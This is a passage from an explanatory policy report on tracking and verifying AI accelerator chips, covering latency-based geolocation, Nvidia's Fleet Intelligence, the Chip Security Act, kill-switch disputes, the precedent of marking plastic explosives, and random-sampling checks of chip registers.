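Signatures prevent this as long as the private key stays in the chip. The computer in Singapore would have to forward each challenge to Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, and wait for the signed reply. Even at the speed of light in a vacuum, the round trip would add 17 milliseconds, so the reply would miss a 10-millisecond limit. But if someone copied the key into the computer in Singapore, that computer could sign the replies itself and meet the limit.

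If the chip does the measuring, the landmarks need to prove their identity too. Scott Best of the chip-security company Rambus told Semiconductor Engineering that a private data centre could imitate well-known servers, so that a chip would seem to be close to one of them when it was really measuring the distance to a server in the same building. He proposes authenticating the network traffic in both directions.

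IAPS estimates that a software-only version of the system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. AI Frontiers cites research in which fewer than 500 landmarks gave good accuracy worldwide. IAPS expects that combining timing with a central register of chips would make large-scale cheating impractical for most smugglers. It is less confident about governments, which can spend far more and may not care about being caught.

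### The test on a B200

Alpay and Alpay, whose maps of memory delays could reveal a GPU's model, also tested whether they could locate a rented B200. They used RIPE Atlas, a public network of small measuring devices around the world. The server didn't answer ordinary pings, so they timed connections to one of its open ports.

Alpay and Alpay received results from 169 of these probes. One reported a round trip of less than a millisecond, which was physically impossible from its distant registered location. They discarded it because that location was presumably wrong. The remaining 168 placed the server within 44 kilometres of the data centre where the provider said it was. They also tried 11 decoy sites, and the reply times ruled out all of them.

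The nearest probe gave the tightest limit on the server's location. Its round trip took 0.79 milliseconds, which puts the server within 79 kilometres of the probe at the speed of light in fibre, or within 119 kilometres at the speed of light in a vacuum. The paper doesn't explain how the 44-kilometre figure follows from this. The figure may come from the overlap of the circles around several probes, which can be smaller than any one circle, or it may be the distance from the claimed site to a best estimate of the server's location.

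Results were less precise where probes were sparse. For an older V100, the nearest probe gave a limit of 298 kilometres, and the overall result was 270 kilometres. In a separate test of a server said to be in Sofia, which used a different set of landmarks, the tightest limit was 3,168 kilometres. Alpay and Alpay report that this test rejected 9 of 11 decoys, but their table lists only ten, one of which, Reykjavik, passed.

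Most of the decoys in that table are easy to reject because cities such as Sydney and Tokyo are thousands of kilometres from Sofia. A harder test would use decoys a few hundred kilometres from the true site, or involve an owner who was trying to mislead the probes.

A more serious limitation is that the probes located the server's network connection, not the GPU. Alpay and Alpay propose using the chip's fingerprint instead of a key to connect the two, and say this would stop an owner from relaying the challenge to a chip elsewhere. But one of their snapshots takes about 2.5 seconds, and a message can travel through fibre to the other side of the Earth and back in about 0.2 seconds. An owner could therefore have a local server answer the probes while the right chip, in another country, takes the fingerprint test. A signature made with a key can be fast enough to be part of the timed reply,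 which is a strong reason to prefer keys.

### Satellite receivers and tags

Satellite positioning is much more precise than timing replies over the internet. A GPS receiver compares signals from several satellites and can find its position to within about three metres under a clear sky. However, the signals are weak and may not get through the walls and metal racks of a data centre. The receiver also does not transmit, so the chip would still have to report its position to someone.

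GPS is also easy to fake. IAPS cites a demonstration in which researchers built equipment to do it for about $200. In 2013, a team from the University of Texas at Austin used false signals to steer an $80 million yacht off course without its instruments detecting anything wrong. Some receivers resist false signals, but they usually need extra antennas or other parts that would be hard to fit on an AI chip. Military GPS signals are encrypted, but civilian products can't use them.

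A chip could instead report which mobile masts and Wi-Fi networks it can detect. This might locate it to within 50 to 500 metres in a city, but the chip would typically need an antenna, and an owner could imitate the networks. Mike Borza of the chip-design company Synopsys adds that someone would have to map all those transmitters and keep the map up to date.

Radio tags have a shorter range. The simplest kind has no battery and uses energy from a nearby reader to send its number, as a contactless bank card does. IAPS gives ranges from about a centimetre to 100 metres, depending on the type, and thinks the tags would be of little use unless everyone had already agreed to install readers. In a declared data centre, readers at the doors could detect when a tagged server left. But a tag identifies only itself, so someone could move a glued-on tag to another machine, as two men in the Super Micro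 case allegedly did with serial-number stickers.

Another idea, which Mark Tehranipoor of the University of Florida described to Semiconductor Engineering, is for each computer to regularly contact those around it. If someone took one away, the others would detect its absence, so a thief would have to move the whole group. The system doesn't reveal where the group is.

### Trackers and metal boxes

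A tracker hidden in a shipment works differently, because the recipient doesn't know it is there. Reuters reported in August 2025, citing unnamed sources, that American authorities had put trackers in selected shipments of AI servers they thought might be going to China. Some trackers were in the packaging and others in the servers. A typical tracker finds its position from satellites and sends it over a mobile network.

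A tracker placed in a crate or server can show investigators which warehouse the shipment went to, and perhaps who took it there. It is less useful for tracking chips for years, because the battery runs out and a recipient who suspects a tracker can look for it. The tracker also no longer shows where a chip is once someone removes the chip from the crate or server.

If every chip had a built-in transmitter that constantly broadcast its identity, the owner could block the signal with a metal enclosure. A shielded room that weakens radio signals by 100 decibels would cut a transmitter's range from 10 kilometres to 10 centimetres. Restoring the range would take 10 billion times the power, so a transmitter as strong as a mobile phone, at 0.2 watts, would need 2,000 megawatts, almost twice as much as the largest known AI data centre uses.

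The transmitter would also need power, so it couldn't transmit while the chip was in storage unless it had its own battery. Data centres need network cables, even through the walls of a shielded room, which is one reason to send challenges over the network instead. But the owner controls the cables and can block the challenges.

### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

The most widely used tool of this kind is Fleet Intelligence, Nvidia's monitoring service for data-centre chips. Nvidia introduced it in 2025 as optional software that customers would install themselves, mainly to keep their machines running well. The company said then that its GPUs contain no hardware tracking technology. The service became generally available in May 2026, free of charge.

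A program on each server reads the chips' power use, temperature, workload, memory performance and errors, and sends the data to Nvidia. It can't change any settings, and Nvidia has published the code so that customers can check what it does. The service also runs attestation daily or on demand. Nvidia says attestation works only on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, although the service can monitor the older Hopper chips in other ways.

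The H100 and H200, the models in the New Jersey smuggling case, are Hopper chips. An auditor checking them would have to trust what software on the owner's server reported, without a signed check from the chip.

Nvidia has said little about how the service measures location. The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips* cites a Reuters report that the service times communication with Nvidia's servers and doesn't use GPS. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) also mentions communication delays, along with data from the server. Neither article explains whether the chip itself signs the timed reply. If only a program on the server hosting the chip answers, the result would locate that server's network connection, as in the B200 test.

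On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require some cloud providers outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. The requirement applies to "neoclouds", companies that specialise in renting out AI hardware. According to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*, when the US Commerce Department audits these companies, they will use Fleet Intelligence to show which chips they have and where the chips are. Nvidia also said it would keep visiting customers' sites after delivery to check that the chips were still there.

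Nvidia says the service covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. This is a lot for a new service, but Scher and Thiergart imagine a single large training run using that many chips. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) points out that the figure doesn't show how well the service detects smuggling. Before the requirement, customers chose whether to install the software, and smugglers had no reason to install it.

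The announcement gave neither a start date nor the exact method for checking locations. Nvidia also hasn't disclosed any penalties, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. Some sellers may adopt the service even without penalties. In *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026), a sales executive at a company with customers in Malaysia said he would gladly promise to use it if that helped his customers get approval to buy GPUs.

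Three days after the announcement, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, appeared before the Senate Banking Committee. In his prepared testimony, he presented Fleet Intelligence as a way to detect and prevent diversion, according to Tom's Guide's *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang grilled by Congress over AI chip smuggling*. At the hearing, he acknowledged that computers with restricted Nvidia chips were reaching China.

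### Copied keys, stand-ins and missing tags

Each engineered signature fails if its connection to the chip breaks. A copied key would be the most damaging failure, because whoever had the copy could answer every challenge as if they had the chip. James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute told AI Frontiers that Nvidia's key is on the die itself, where it is very small and difficult to remove. Removing it would take highly specialised tools, but a determined group might have them. An executive at the test-equipment company Keysight also worries that someone could extract secrets from discarded chips and use them to give another chip a false identity.

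Chipmakers try to make it difficult and expensive to extract a chip's key. A verifier could also cancel any key used in two distant places at once and reject replies from chips listed as scrapped. But if only the copy of a key were ever used, the verifier would see no contradiction, so these checks guard mainly against careless cheating.

Inspectors can detect a substituted device more easily when they are on site, because they can connect to each machine and have its chips sign a new challenge. To detect substitutions between visits, Aarne proposes combining attestation with tamper-evident cameras and records of who enters the building.

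The usual safeguard against tag removal is a seal that visibly breaks when someone takes it off. An inspector who finds a broken seal knows that something happened, but not where the chip went. Putting the identity in the die avoids this problem because the owner can't peel it off.

### When a chip does not answer

Plutonium emits neutrons whether or not its owner cooperates, but a chip's signature is a reply to a query. The owner can prevent that reply by unplugging the network cable, switching off the power, or leaving the chip in its box.

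A chip may also send no signal for many innocent reasons. It may have failed or be a spare in a storeroom. Its data centre may have lost power or its internet connection, and some military and research computers are deliberately kept offline.

Suppose a register contains 100,000 chips, and smugglers have taken 100 of them and switched off their replies. If 1 per cent of the others are offline on a typical day, about 1,000 legitimate chips are silent too, so only about one silent chip in eleven has been smuggled. Waiting helps if most outages are short. If one legitimate outage in a hundred lasts more than a month, then after a month only about 10 legitimate chips are still silent, and about ten in eleven of the silent chips have been smuggled. But spares can sit in a storeroom for a year. A few hundred of them would again outnumber the smuggled chips, and someone would have to count them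 in person.

IAPS suggests that regulators focus their investigations on chips that never report or have stopped reporting. A stronger measure would make a chip stop working, or run more slowly, when it couldn't confirm its location. This would remove much of the benefit of preventing a chip from reporting, but a network fault could shut down an honest customer's data centre. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress told Semiconductor Engineering that the ability to disable chips remotely could also create new security weaknesses, whereas only checking their location would not.

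Physical inspections can leave the same ambiguity. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reports that Huang told the Senate Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer, after it could not carry out some shipment inspections. The Justice Department is investigating whether Megaspeed smuggled chips to China. Huang said Nvidia was also investigating and had found no proof.

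## What follows from depending on the chipmaker

Plutonium gives off neutrons no matter who produced it or when, but a chip can sign a reply only if its designer gave it a key. Anyone who relies on these chip signatures therefore also depends on decisions by Nvidia and a few other companies.

### Chips already in use

No one publishes a count of the world's AI accelerators, but Nvidia's sales give a rough idea. In October 2025 Jensen Huang said the company had sold 4 million Hopper GPUs outside China and expected to ship 20 million of the next two generations, Blackwell and Rubin, by the end of 2026. He counted each die as a GPU, and Blackwell and Rubin have two dies per package, so the 20 million GPUs are about 10 million packages. If the forecast was right, customers have about 14 million fairly recent Nvidia accelerators, as well as older ones and those from other makers. The 100,000 or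 so GPUs that CBS News reports for Fleet Intelligence, Nvidia's monitoring service, are less than 1 per cent of those 14 million.

Most of the other chips could probably gain location verification without new hardware. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a successful demonstration on H100s, which belong to the Hopper generation. Nvidia's own service runs attestation only on Blackwell and later chips, so including the 4 million Hopper chips seems to be partly Nvidia's choice. The company introduced this kind of attestation with the H100, so the older A100 would need another method.

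A firmware update is also much faster than a redesign. Major changes to a chip's architecture typically take two to three years, while Transformer cites an IAPS estimate that a location feature using the existing keys could be ready in as little as six months. But the owner normally has to install the update. A company that wants to keep buying from Nvidia has a reason to do so, but a smuggler can keep the old firmware. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* gives an estimate that 140,000 chips were smuggled to China in 2024. Any such estimate is rough, but that many chips would be enough for a large training run.

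The alternative to updating old chips is to wait for new ones to replace them. Suppose that sales double every year and that every new chip has the feature. Each year's sales then roughly equal all earlier sales combined, so the old chips make up about half of the total after one year, a quarter after two, and an eighth after three.

Despite this seemingly quick progress, the number of old chips has hardly changed. If 10 per cent of them fail each year, 59 per cent (0.9⁵) still work after five years. Of the 4 million Hopper chips, about 2.4 million would be left, enough for more than twenty clusters of 100,000. The best argument for waiting is that old chips become less useful as newer ones get faster. An owner can partly make up for this by using more old chips, but the larger cluster would need more power and be harder to hide.

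### Makers outside the scheme

Nvidia's keys can't identify a chip made by Huawei. Huawei has no obvious reason to add a feature that lets American officials locate its chips, and leaving it out could help sell them. Transformer reports a worry that foreign governments would see tracked chips as suspect and buy from Huawei instead.

For now, buyers who made that choice would get less powerful chips. FDD Action (2026), an American advocacy group that supports tracking, quotes the former official Chris McGuire, who said in early 2026 that the best American AI chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's best and would be seventeen times as powerful by 2027. To match 100,000 of the best American chips, a developer would need 500,000 of Huawei's best at the first ratio and 1.7 million at the second. The second ratio is a forecast from someone who worked on the policy. China is also trying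 to catch up, and in 2025 it reportedly planned to triple its production of AI chips within a year.

For a company that can buy from Nvidia, the gap makes unmarked Huawei chips a poor substitute. The gap matters less to a government that cannot buy from Nvidia or does not want to be watched. Huawei's chips already fill the large data centre in Inner Mongolia that Epoch AI analysed from satellite images.

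Under an agreement that included China, Beijing could order Huawei to add keys. The other side would then have to trust Huawei's certificates, with no independent way of knowing which chip holds which key. A manufacturer working with its government could put the same key in two chips and hide one of the chips. It could also issue a valid certificate to a cheap device that isn't an accelerator. A careful verifier might catch some of this by inspecting chips on site or comparing their fingerprints, but couldn't detect it from the signatures alone.

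China would have the same problem with Nvidia's certificates. Inspectors in North Korea faced many obstacles, but they did not have to rely on the government's word about the isotopes in its plutonium.

### The dispute over backdoors

People being checked also have to trust that the chip does nothing more than identify itself. It could contain a *backdoor*, which is a hidden way to bypass its normal security, or a *kill switch*, which lets someone disable it from a distance.

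On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator said it had met Nvidia about "serious security issues" with the company's chips. The dispute concerned the H20, a less powerful chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market to comply with American export limits. *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025) quotes a press report in which the regulator said American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips have location tracking and can be shut down remotely. The regulator did not name the experts. Paul Triolo, a consultant who follows Chinese technology, said he was sceptical and pointed to the lack of detail.

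Nvidia denied the claim in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, writing that its GPUs "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025) identifies the writer as David Reber Jr., the company's chief security officer, who used to work on cybersecurity for the American government.

No one has published evidence that the H20 has a kill switch, but the idea was already public when the regulator raised it. In the spring of 2025, Reuters reported that Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former physicist, was planning a bill with rules for tracking chips and preventing unlicensed ones from starting up. Foster said much of the tracking technology was already in Nvidia's products, and independent experts agreed. On the day Nvidia published its denial, White House science adviser Michael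 Kratsios confirmed that officials were discussing software or physical changes to chips for better location tracking (Taipei Times, 2025).

American supporters of tracking stress that existing chips already have the necessary keys and need only new software, which suits a regulator in Washington who wants results within a year. But to a regulator in Beijing, it means that a chip that doesn't report its location today could start doing so after an update. The chip's owner can refuse updates, but may then miss security fixes.

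Nvidia could let Chinese engineers examine the chip, which would help but couldn't prove that nothing is hidden in it. Researchers have shown that someone at the factory can sabotage a circuit by changing only its dopants, the traces of other elements that make silicon conduct. This adds no parts and doesn't alter the layout, so it is very hard to detect even with an electron microscope. Nuclear arms control specialists have tried for about three decades to develop electronic instruments that both sides could trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple ones.

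### The Chip Security Act

The American proposal to require such a feature is the Chip Security Act. Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced the Senate version, U.S. Congress' *Chip Security Act* (2025), in May 2025, and Representative Bill Huizenga sponsored the House version. A House committee approved Huizenga's bill by 42 votes to none on 26 March 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*. Three months later he offered a longer text, the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), as an amendment to the annual defence bill, to which lawmakers often attach other measures.

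The requirements became much looser between the two texts.

| | Senate bill, May 2025 | House amendment, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline after enactment | 180 days | One year |
| What exported chips need | Location verification | Site audits, company declarations, pings or another approved method |
| Disabling chips | Officials must study ways to modify smuggled chips | Nothing directs officials to require a kill switch |
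| Reports of diversion | Exporters must report credible information | Officials may require reports when a check fails |

The company declarations in the June text are statements signed by people, not cryptographic attestations performed by chips. An American company, or another that the Commerce Department considers reliable, could declare all its chips accounted for if it kept them under continuous and secure control. A data centre could therefore comply even if its chips had no engineered signature. This addresses the industry's objection that some data centres have no outside network connection, but the law might therefore add engineered signatures to few chips.

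The text also covers only chips that are exported or change hands abroad. It exempts chips in the United States, including those in the three largest known AI data centres. That makes sense for an anti-smuggling law, but an international agreement to limit training would need a much broader rule, since other countries would want to know about American chips too.

#### What the text says about kill switches

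The June amendment says it may not be read as directing the Commerce Department to require a mechanism that hinders a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". (A chip with geofencing would stop working outside a permitted area.) A similar clause covers location features that need physical changes to the hardware.

The clause prevents anyone from using the Act to argue that the department has to require a kill switch, but it doesn't forbid Nvidia to build one or stop Congress from requiring one later. It is therefore weaker than the explicit ban on kill switches described by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the Act. Foster, who cosponsored the Act, plans to propose a kill-switch requirement next year. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) reports that under his plan, advanced processors would need a licence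 to operate and would have to verify it before connecting. A Chinese buyer who read both proposals might reasonably see the Act as preparation for Foster's plan.

#### The arguments for and against

Supporters say pings would reveal very little about a customer. According to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the software would locate a chip to within about 50 miles (80 kilometres) and could not access its calculations. The companies would hold the data, and the chip's owner would control the software. Operators already collect much more detailed information about each GPU's power use and temperature.

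They also expect tracking to increase exports. If officials can't tell where chips go, they must either block sales to countries where smuggling is likely or accept the smuggling. With reliable tracking, they could approve more sales to those countries. The June text includes a request for the Commerce Department to consider such changes, but no guarantee that it will make any.

The cost looks small. Transformer cites an IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 new landmark servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. That is more than the $1 million IAPS gave for a software-only system, but even $12.5 million is less than the price of one of the larger smuggled shipments. Renting ordinary cloud servers as landmarks, as the demonstration on H100s did, might be cheaper.

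The chip industry mainly objects that the technology is not ready. In July 2025 trade groups asked Congress for a comprehensive technical review first, and in March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Foster told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had said to him, "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They never put it in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to questions about it. Calling the requirements infeasible became hard to defend after Nvidia decided in November 2026 to require location checks from some of its own customers.

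A better objection is that the system is untested. Most published demonstrations have involved owners who were not trying to deceive anyone, and a system that works with them may still fail with a smuggler. A paid team of attackers could test it on a few hundred chips before it is deployed, though supporters are right that nobody can test it worldwide first.

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy objects that a location feature could create weaknesses for attackers to exploit. Supporters answer that pings would use secure channels Nvidia already operates. This reduces the risk but doesn't remove it, since any new code can have bugs. The June text directs officials to prioritize confidentiality and cybersecurity risks when they consider stronger mechanisms.

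The amendment also addresses the industry's other worry, losing customers to foreign rivals. The Commerce Department would compare foreign chips with American ones every year. It could waive the requirements if they placed an undue burden on American competitiveness and conflicted with national security, and if its other export powers had not dealt with a large enough supply of foreign chips that the law doesn't cover. The department would have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a detailed quantitative case. If Huawei succeeded, Nvidia's chips, like Huawei's, could therefore end up with no legal requirement to carry a signature.

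#### Where the bill stands

As of 4 December 2026, the Act was close to becoming law. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed, agreed on 3 December to include the Act in the final defence bill. Her sources said that the Act and two related measures had changed very little. Congress had not yet released the final text, so the Act's terms could differ from the June version. Both chambers still had to pass the defence bill, as they have every year for more than half a century.

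The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* describes the Act as requiring chipmakers to notify the government if they suspect that prohibited users have their chips. Under the June text, this requirement would depend on the rules the Commerce Department wrote.

Support for the Act also depends on the politics of selling to China. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told Transformer in 2025 that location checks make sense only while the American government wants to restrict China's access to chips. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia later halted its H200 shipments to China. Opposition in Congress to such sales grew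 in November after a scandal over Huang's relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, the Singapore customer under investigation for smuggling. Within a year, American policy moved from approving large sales to nearly passing a tracking law, and it could move back, whereas plutonium, with a half-life of 24,000 years, stays radioactive whatever the policy.

### Monitoring equipment outside the chip

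Some researchers think rivals should put monitoring equipment around AI chips instead of trying to build chips that both sides trust. This would work with any maker's chips, including those already installed, so no one would have to wait for Nvidia or Huawei to build new ones.

One design monitors the optical fibres that carry data in and out of a group of servers. A passive splitter, a piece of glass with no electronics, divides the light so that a monitoring device receives a copy of everything on the fibre. For each stretch of data, the device calculates a *hash*, a short number that would almost certainly change if anyone altered the data but that doesn't reveal what the data was. The inspectors receive only the hashes, and the owner keeps the data.

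Later the inspectors choose some hashes at random. The owner has to supply the matching data to a secure computer system inside the building. The system checks the data against the agreed rules and releases only the result. Each side uses processors it trusts, and the two sides compare answers. The only parts both sides have to trust are simple ones, such as the splitters, the one-way data links and the enclosures, which engineers from either side can take apart.

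Most of this equipment is for checking what chips compute, not for finding or identifying them. But the same idea also works for identifying chips, since an inspector can put her own seal and camera on a rack of Huawei servers without trusting anything Huawei built.

This approach requires the owner to send all data leaving the servers through the monitored fibres, and to let inspectors look for hidden cables and radio links. Someone has to guard the equipment with cameras, sensors or staff, because nobody knows how to make electronics that a skilled government could not tamper with in private. The two sides also need a procedure for false alarms, because a stray particle can flip a bit and make a hash fail to match even when nobody has cheated. An agreement would soon collapse if inspectors treated every fault as a violation.

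Advocates also want the equipment to cost less than 10 per cent of the price of the servers it monitors, and ideally less than 1 per cent. They want to install it within weeks or months, using parts that companies already make. No one has yet built such a system at the scale of a large data centre.

The hardest requirement is that inspectors know about the building. Like Mittelsteadt's sensor, a splitter works only where someone has installed it, so a government that helped a domestic company hide its chips could evade the system. Critics therefore say that rivals would still need a chip-tracking method they both trust. Advocates acknowledge the problem and mostly treat it as a separate, political one.

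### A precedent in plastic explosives

Governments have agreed once before to give a dangerous product a signature that it lacked. In December 1988 a bomb containing the plastic explosive Semtex destroyed an airliner over Lockerbie in Scotland and killed 270 people. Plastic explosives release so little vapour that detection equipment had great difficulty finding them. In March 1991 governments meeting in Montreal adopted the Convention on the Marking of Plastic Explosives for the Purpose of Detection. Each member state must prevent anyone on its territory from making plastic explosives without adding one of a short list of chemicals that evaporate more easily. For one of these chemicals, DMNB, the original rules required a concentration of only 0.1 per cent by mass.

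The treaty also covers explosives made before its rules applied. Under Article IV, each state must keep strict control over who holds its old unmarked stocks. Owners outside the military and police have three years to use them up, destroy them, mark them or make them permanently ineffective. The military and police have fifteen years, and this does not apply to explosives that are already an integral part of an authorised military device. If a state finds any other unmarked explosives in its territory, it must have them destroyed as soon as possible.

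Accelerators raise the same problem of old stock, and a similar rule could work for companies, which would have three years to update their chips, scrap them or wear them out. Updating firmware may even be easier than mixing a chemical into an old explosive. But fifteen years is far too long for military chips. The H100 went on sale in 2022, so an army that received one then could have kept it unmarked until 2037, long after it had become obsolete. Destroying old chips would also be much more expensive than destroying old explosives. At an assumed price of $30,000 each, 4 million Hopper chips would have cost $120 billion.

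The convention on marking plastic explosives also depended on manufacturers. It could take effect only after 35 states had joined, including at least five that had declared themselves producers of plastic explosives, and this took until 1998. Advanced chips are made in fewer places, so an agreement on chips would need fewer producers to join, but each one would be harder to do without. China would be the hardest producer to persuade.

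The chemicals that mark explosives have advantages over a key in a chip. They evaporate without power, a network connection or the holder's cooperation, although a well-sealed container can hold the vapour in. They show that an explosive is present without identifying the individual block, so the authorities don't need a register of every block. A chip's key can identify one chip among millions, but only after the chip responds.

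The explosives treaty also avoided the backdoor dispute almost entirely. The list of chemicals is public, and any state can make them, add them to its explosives and test for them with its own instruments. DMNB can't transmit its location to its manufacturer or stop the explosive from working. The states that signed were mostly worried about terrorists, whom they all wanted to catch, whereas under an AI agreement rival governments would be asked to let each other check their chips.

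## Accounting for chips that cannot be sensed

Inspectors who can't sense a hidden chip can instead try to show that none has gone missing. They would record every accelerator when it left the factory, track it to its owner, and keep checking on it until it was destroyed. If the records had no gaps, nobody would need to search a country for secret chips, because every chip would be accounted for. Banks similarly detect theft by counting the money in the vault.

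### From the factory to the furnace

Baker worked out such a scheme for chips in detail. He uses it to show that inspectors could account for chips mainly with methods that have worked in nuclear arms control, though he doesn't recommend it as a policy. Each state would ensure that every AI chip had a unique identifier, and would report the location and specifications of its chips and chipmaking machines to an international organisation. Data-centre chips would be allowed only in factories, data centres, storage sites and destruction sites, or in transit between them for a limited time. If an inspector found one anywhere else, it would be a violation, whatever the owner's explanation.

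The scheme covers each way a chip could escape the records.

| How a chip could escape | Checks in Baker's scheme |
|---|---|
| A factory reports fewer chips than it makes | Counters on the machines, records of materials bought, monitored gates |
| A declared factory has undeclared machines | Inspections, checks of the building's design, monitored gates |
| A state builds a secret factory | Satellite images, suppliers' sales records, inspections of suspicious sites |
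| Someone diverts chips in transit | Cameras, vehicle trackers, checks at the destination |
| An owner removes chips from a data centre or store | Random checks of identifiers, cameras |
| An owner falsely reports destroying chips | Inspectors who watch the destruction, or storage until the chips are obsolete |

Some of the checks are meant to prevent particular tricks. For example, an owner who couldn't produce a chip might claim to have shipped it the day before. Baker suggests making sites keep each chip for a minimum period after it arrives, so that enough chips are always available to inspect. Inspectors would also watch the exits in case staff moved undeclared chips from room to room ahead of them.

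Baker tentatively considers the scheme highly reliable, because a state that wanted to hide and use many chips would have to get past at least five layers of checks. These layers are not fully independent, however, because the transfer records and the random checks both rely on the identifiers. An owner who could copy an identifier onto a dummy would weaken both.

### Which nuclear tools carry over

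Krawec compared 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate states' nuclear programmes with possible counterparts for AI. She considered how technically complex each counterpart would be, who would have to cooperate, who would want it, and how long it would take. Many of the 24 tools depend on measuring nuclear material, but several do not, and she discussed three of them in detail.

The first is a database of public information. IAEA software collects news, scientific papers and company announcements twice a day, and analysts check the results. An AI version could include shipping information about computer hardware. Krawec rates its feasibility as high, because independent researchers could build it without anyone's permission. She gives a medium rating to voluntary reporting, in which states report more to the IAEA than they have to, or report more often. The AI version would depend on companies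 being willing to do the same.

Her third example is the physical inventory listing, which gives the type, quantity, form and location of every item of nuclear material at a facility. The AI counterpart would be a confidential list of the hardware in a data centre, and Krawec rates its feasibility as low. The problem is that no central body has the power to demand the lists and check them. There is no technical obstacle, since an operator needs some such list anyway to manage repairs.

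Scher and Thiergart rate a registry of chip owners and locations as highly feasible in less than a year, but they assume that the major powers strongly want an agreement, with a determination like that of the United States after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Their rating does not necessarily contradict Krawec, who is judging what is possible at present. A registry could be out of reach today but easy to set up once governments wanted one.

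A database of news, the most feasible of Krawec's three tools, would also reveal the least about individual chips. It might show that a company had bought 50,000 accelerators, but not whether they were all still in its data centre. Customs records are more specific. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, suggest looking for regions that import far more chips than their declared data centres need. They note that a state could avoid this check by making its own chips or using older ones. A false customs form would also defeat the check. In the New Jersey case, for example, the accelerators would have appeared in the data as adapters.

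### Checking 300 chips

Examining millions of chips one by one would take too long, so Scher and Thiergart propose checking a random sample. Suppose an owner has replaced 1 per cent of the declared chips with dummies. A chip picked at random is genuine with probability 0.99, and 300 chips picked at random are all genuine with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. The chance of finding at least one dummy is therefore

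1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95 per cent

Baker gives a formula for the number of checks needed to reach any chosen probability of detection, *p*. For a single round of checks, it is

*n* = ln(1 − *p*) / ln(1 − *M*/*N*)

where *M* is the number of missing chips and *N* is the number on the register. Only the fraction *M*/*N* matters, so 300 checks work as well for ten million chips as for a hundred thousand, provided 1 per cent are missing. If only 0.1 per cent are missing, the inspectors need about 3,000 checks.

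If a register listed the roughly 14 million recent Nvidia accelerators and 100,000 were missing, about 420 checks would give a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing chip. If 5,000 were missing, it would take about 8,400 checks. By comparison, the IAEA verified about 25,000 seals a year in 2019 and 2020, according to Baker.

The calculation is the same whether the missing chips are in one secret building or twenty. This is a big advantage over satellite searches, which are much less likely to find small sites. Baker and colleagues likewise argue that checking a chip's chain of custody, the record of who has held it and where, could work even if a developer split training among small clusters.

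But the inspectors have to pick chips from the whole register. Suppose there are 100 data centres with 10,000 chips each, and one of them contains only dummies. Again, 1 per cent of the chips are missing. If inspectors visit three data centres at random and check 100 chips at each, they have only a 3 per cent chance of visiting the one with the dummies. Checking three chips at every data centre would certainly expose the dummies with the same 300 checks, but would require many more journeys.

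### What it takes to check one chip

These figures assume that an inspector always recognises a dummy. If she recognises one only with probability *q*, her chance of finding any in 300 checks is

1 − (1 − 0.01*q*)³⁰⁰

With *q* at 0.2, this is only 45 per cent. If she only reads a number on a label that the owner has copied, *q* is zero and no number of checks will help.

A nuclear inspector can use a radiation detector to confirm that a container holds plutonium, and can identify the container by the number on its seal. A chip inspector would need a signed reply or a hardware fingerprint, and the chip must be working and powered to produce either.

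Chips in storage would therefore take longer to check. If unpacking a chip, installing it in a test server and starting it takes 15 minutes, 300 chips take 75 hours. The inspector would also need a way to deal with chips that didn't start, since some would be genuine chips that had failed.

Seals could reduce this work. After identifying a chip, the inspector could seal its server and later check only that the seal was intact. Scher and Thiergart suggest seals on chips or their packaging, along with cameras to detect removal or replacement. A seal would work well on a crate of spares, but working servers need repairs. If 10 per cent of chips fail each year, a data centre with 10,000 of them has nearly three failures a day. Staff would have to break a seal for each replacement, and an inspector would have to watch the work or a camera record it.

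### Correct records and complete records

Baker and colleagues say that declarations must be both correct and complete. For a register of chips, *correct* means that every declared chip is at its registered location, and *complete* means that there are no other chips. Random sampling tests only whether the register is correct, because inspectors choose chips from the register and so can never pick an undeclared one. They could find every declared chip in place and still miss a secret cluster elsewhere.

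To show that the register is complete, inspectors need to know how many chips should exist:

chips that should exist = starting stock + chips made − chips destroyed

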